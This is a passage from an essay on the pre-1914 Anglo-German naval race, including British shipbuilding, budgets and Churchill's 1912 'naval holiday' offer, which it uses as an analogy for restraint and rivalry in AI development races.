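Britain kept ordering about five large warships a year from 1910 to 1913, both before and after the German slowdown. Its naval budget rose from about £44 million in 1911 to more than £51 million in 1914, although the chancellor, David Lloyd George, fought in cabinet for cuts. One reason was that Germany was no longer its only important rival. Austria-Hungary and Italy were building dreadnoughts in the Mediterranean, which a German slowdown could not stop, and Britain had already brought battleships home from there to face the German fleet.

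Historians disagree about what Britain would have built if the war had not begun. Nicholas Lambert argues that by the summer of 1914 Churchill, then the minister responsible for the navy, had decided to replace some of the planned battleships with cheaper submarines and other small craft. Christopher Bell thinks Lambert exaggerates the change. If Lambert is right, spending on battleships was about to fall, but at least as much because of money and new technology as because of German restraint.

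Relations between Britain and Germany did improve. They worked together to contain the Balkan wars of 1912 and 1913 and settled some colonial disputes. So a rival's restraint may reduce hostility without slowing the leader, and in several models of AI races lower hostility makes both sides safer. But better relations didn't keep Britain and Germany from going to war in 1914, over a crisis that had little to do with ships.

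A leader in battleships should be slower to relax than a leader in AI, because a dreadnought, unlike AI, posed no danger to the country that built it. Slowing down would only have saved Britain money. As an island that imported much of its food, Britain also wanted a wide margin at sea for its own sake and was willing to pay for it.

Even so, Britain came closer than any AI company has to telling a trailing rival how it would respond to restraint. In March 1912 Churchill announced that Britain would keep a 60 percent lead over Germany in dreadnoughts. If Germany built none in a given year, he said, Britain would build none either, so if Germany skipped three ships, Britain would skip five. He repeated the offer of a "naval holiday" in 1913. Germany turned it down, partly because a holiday would have kept it in second place.
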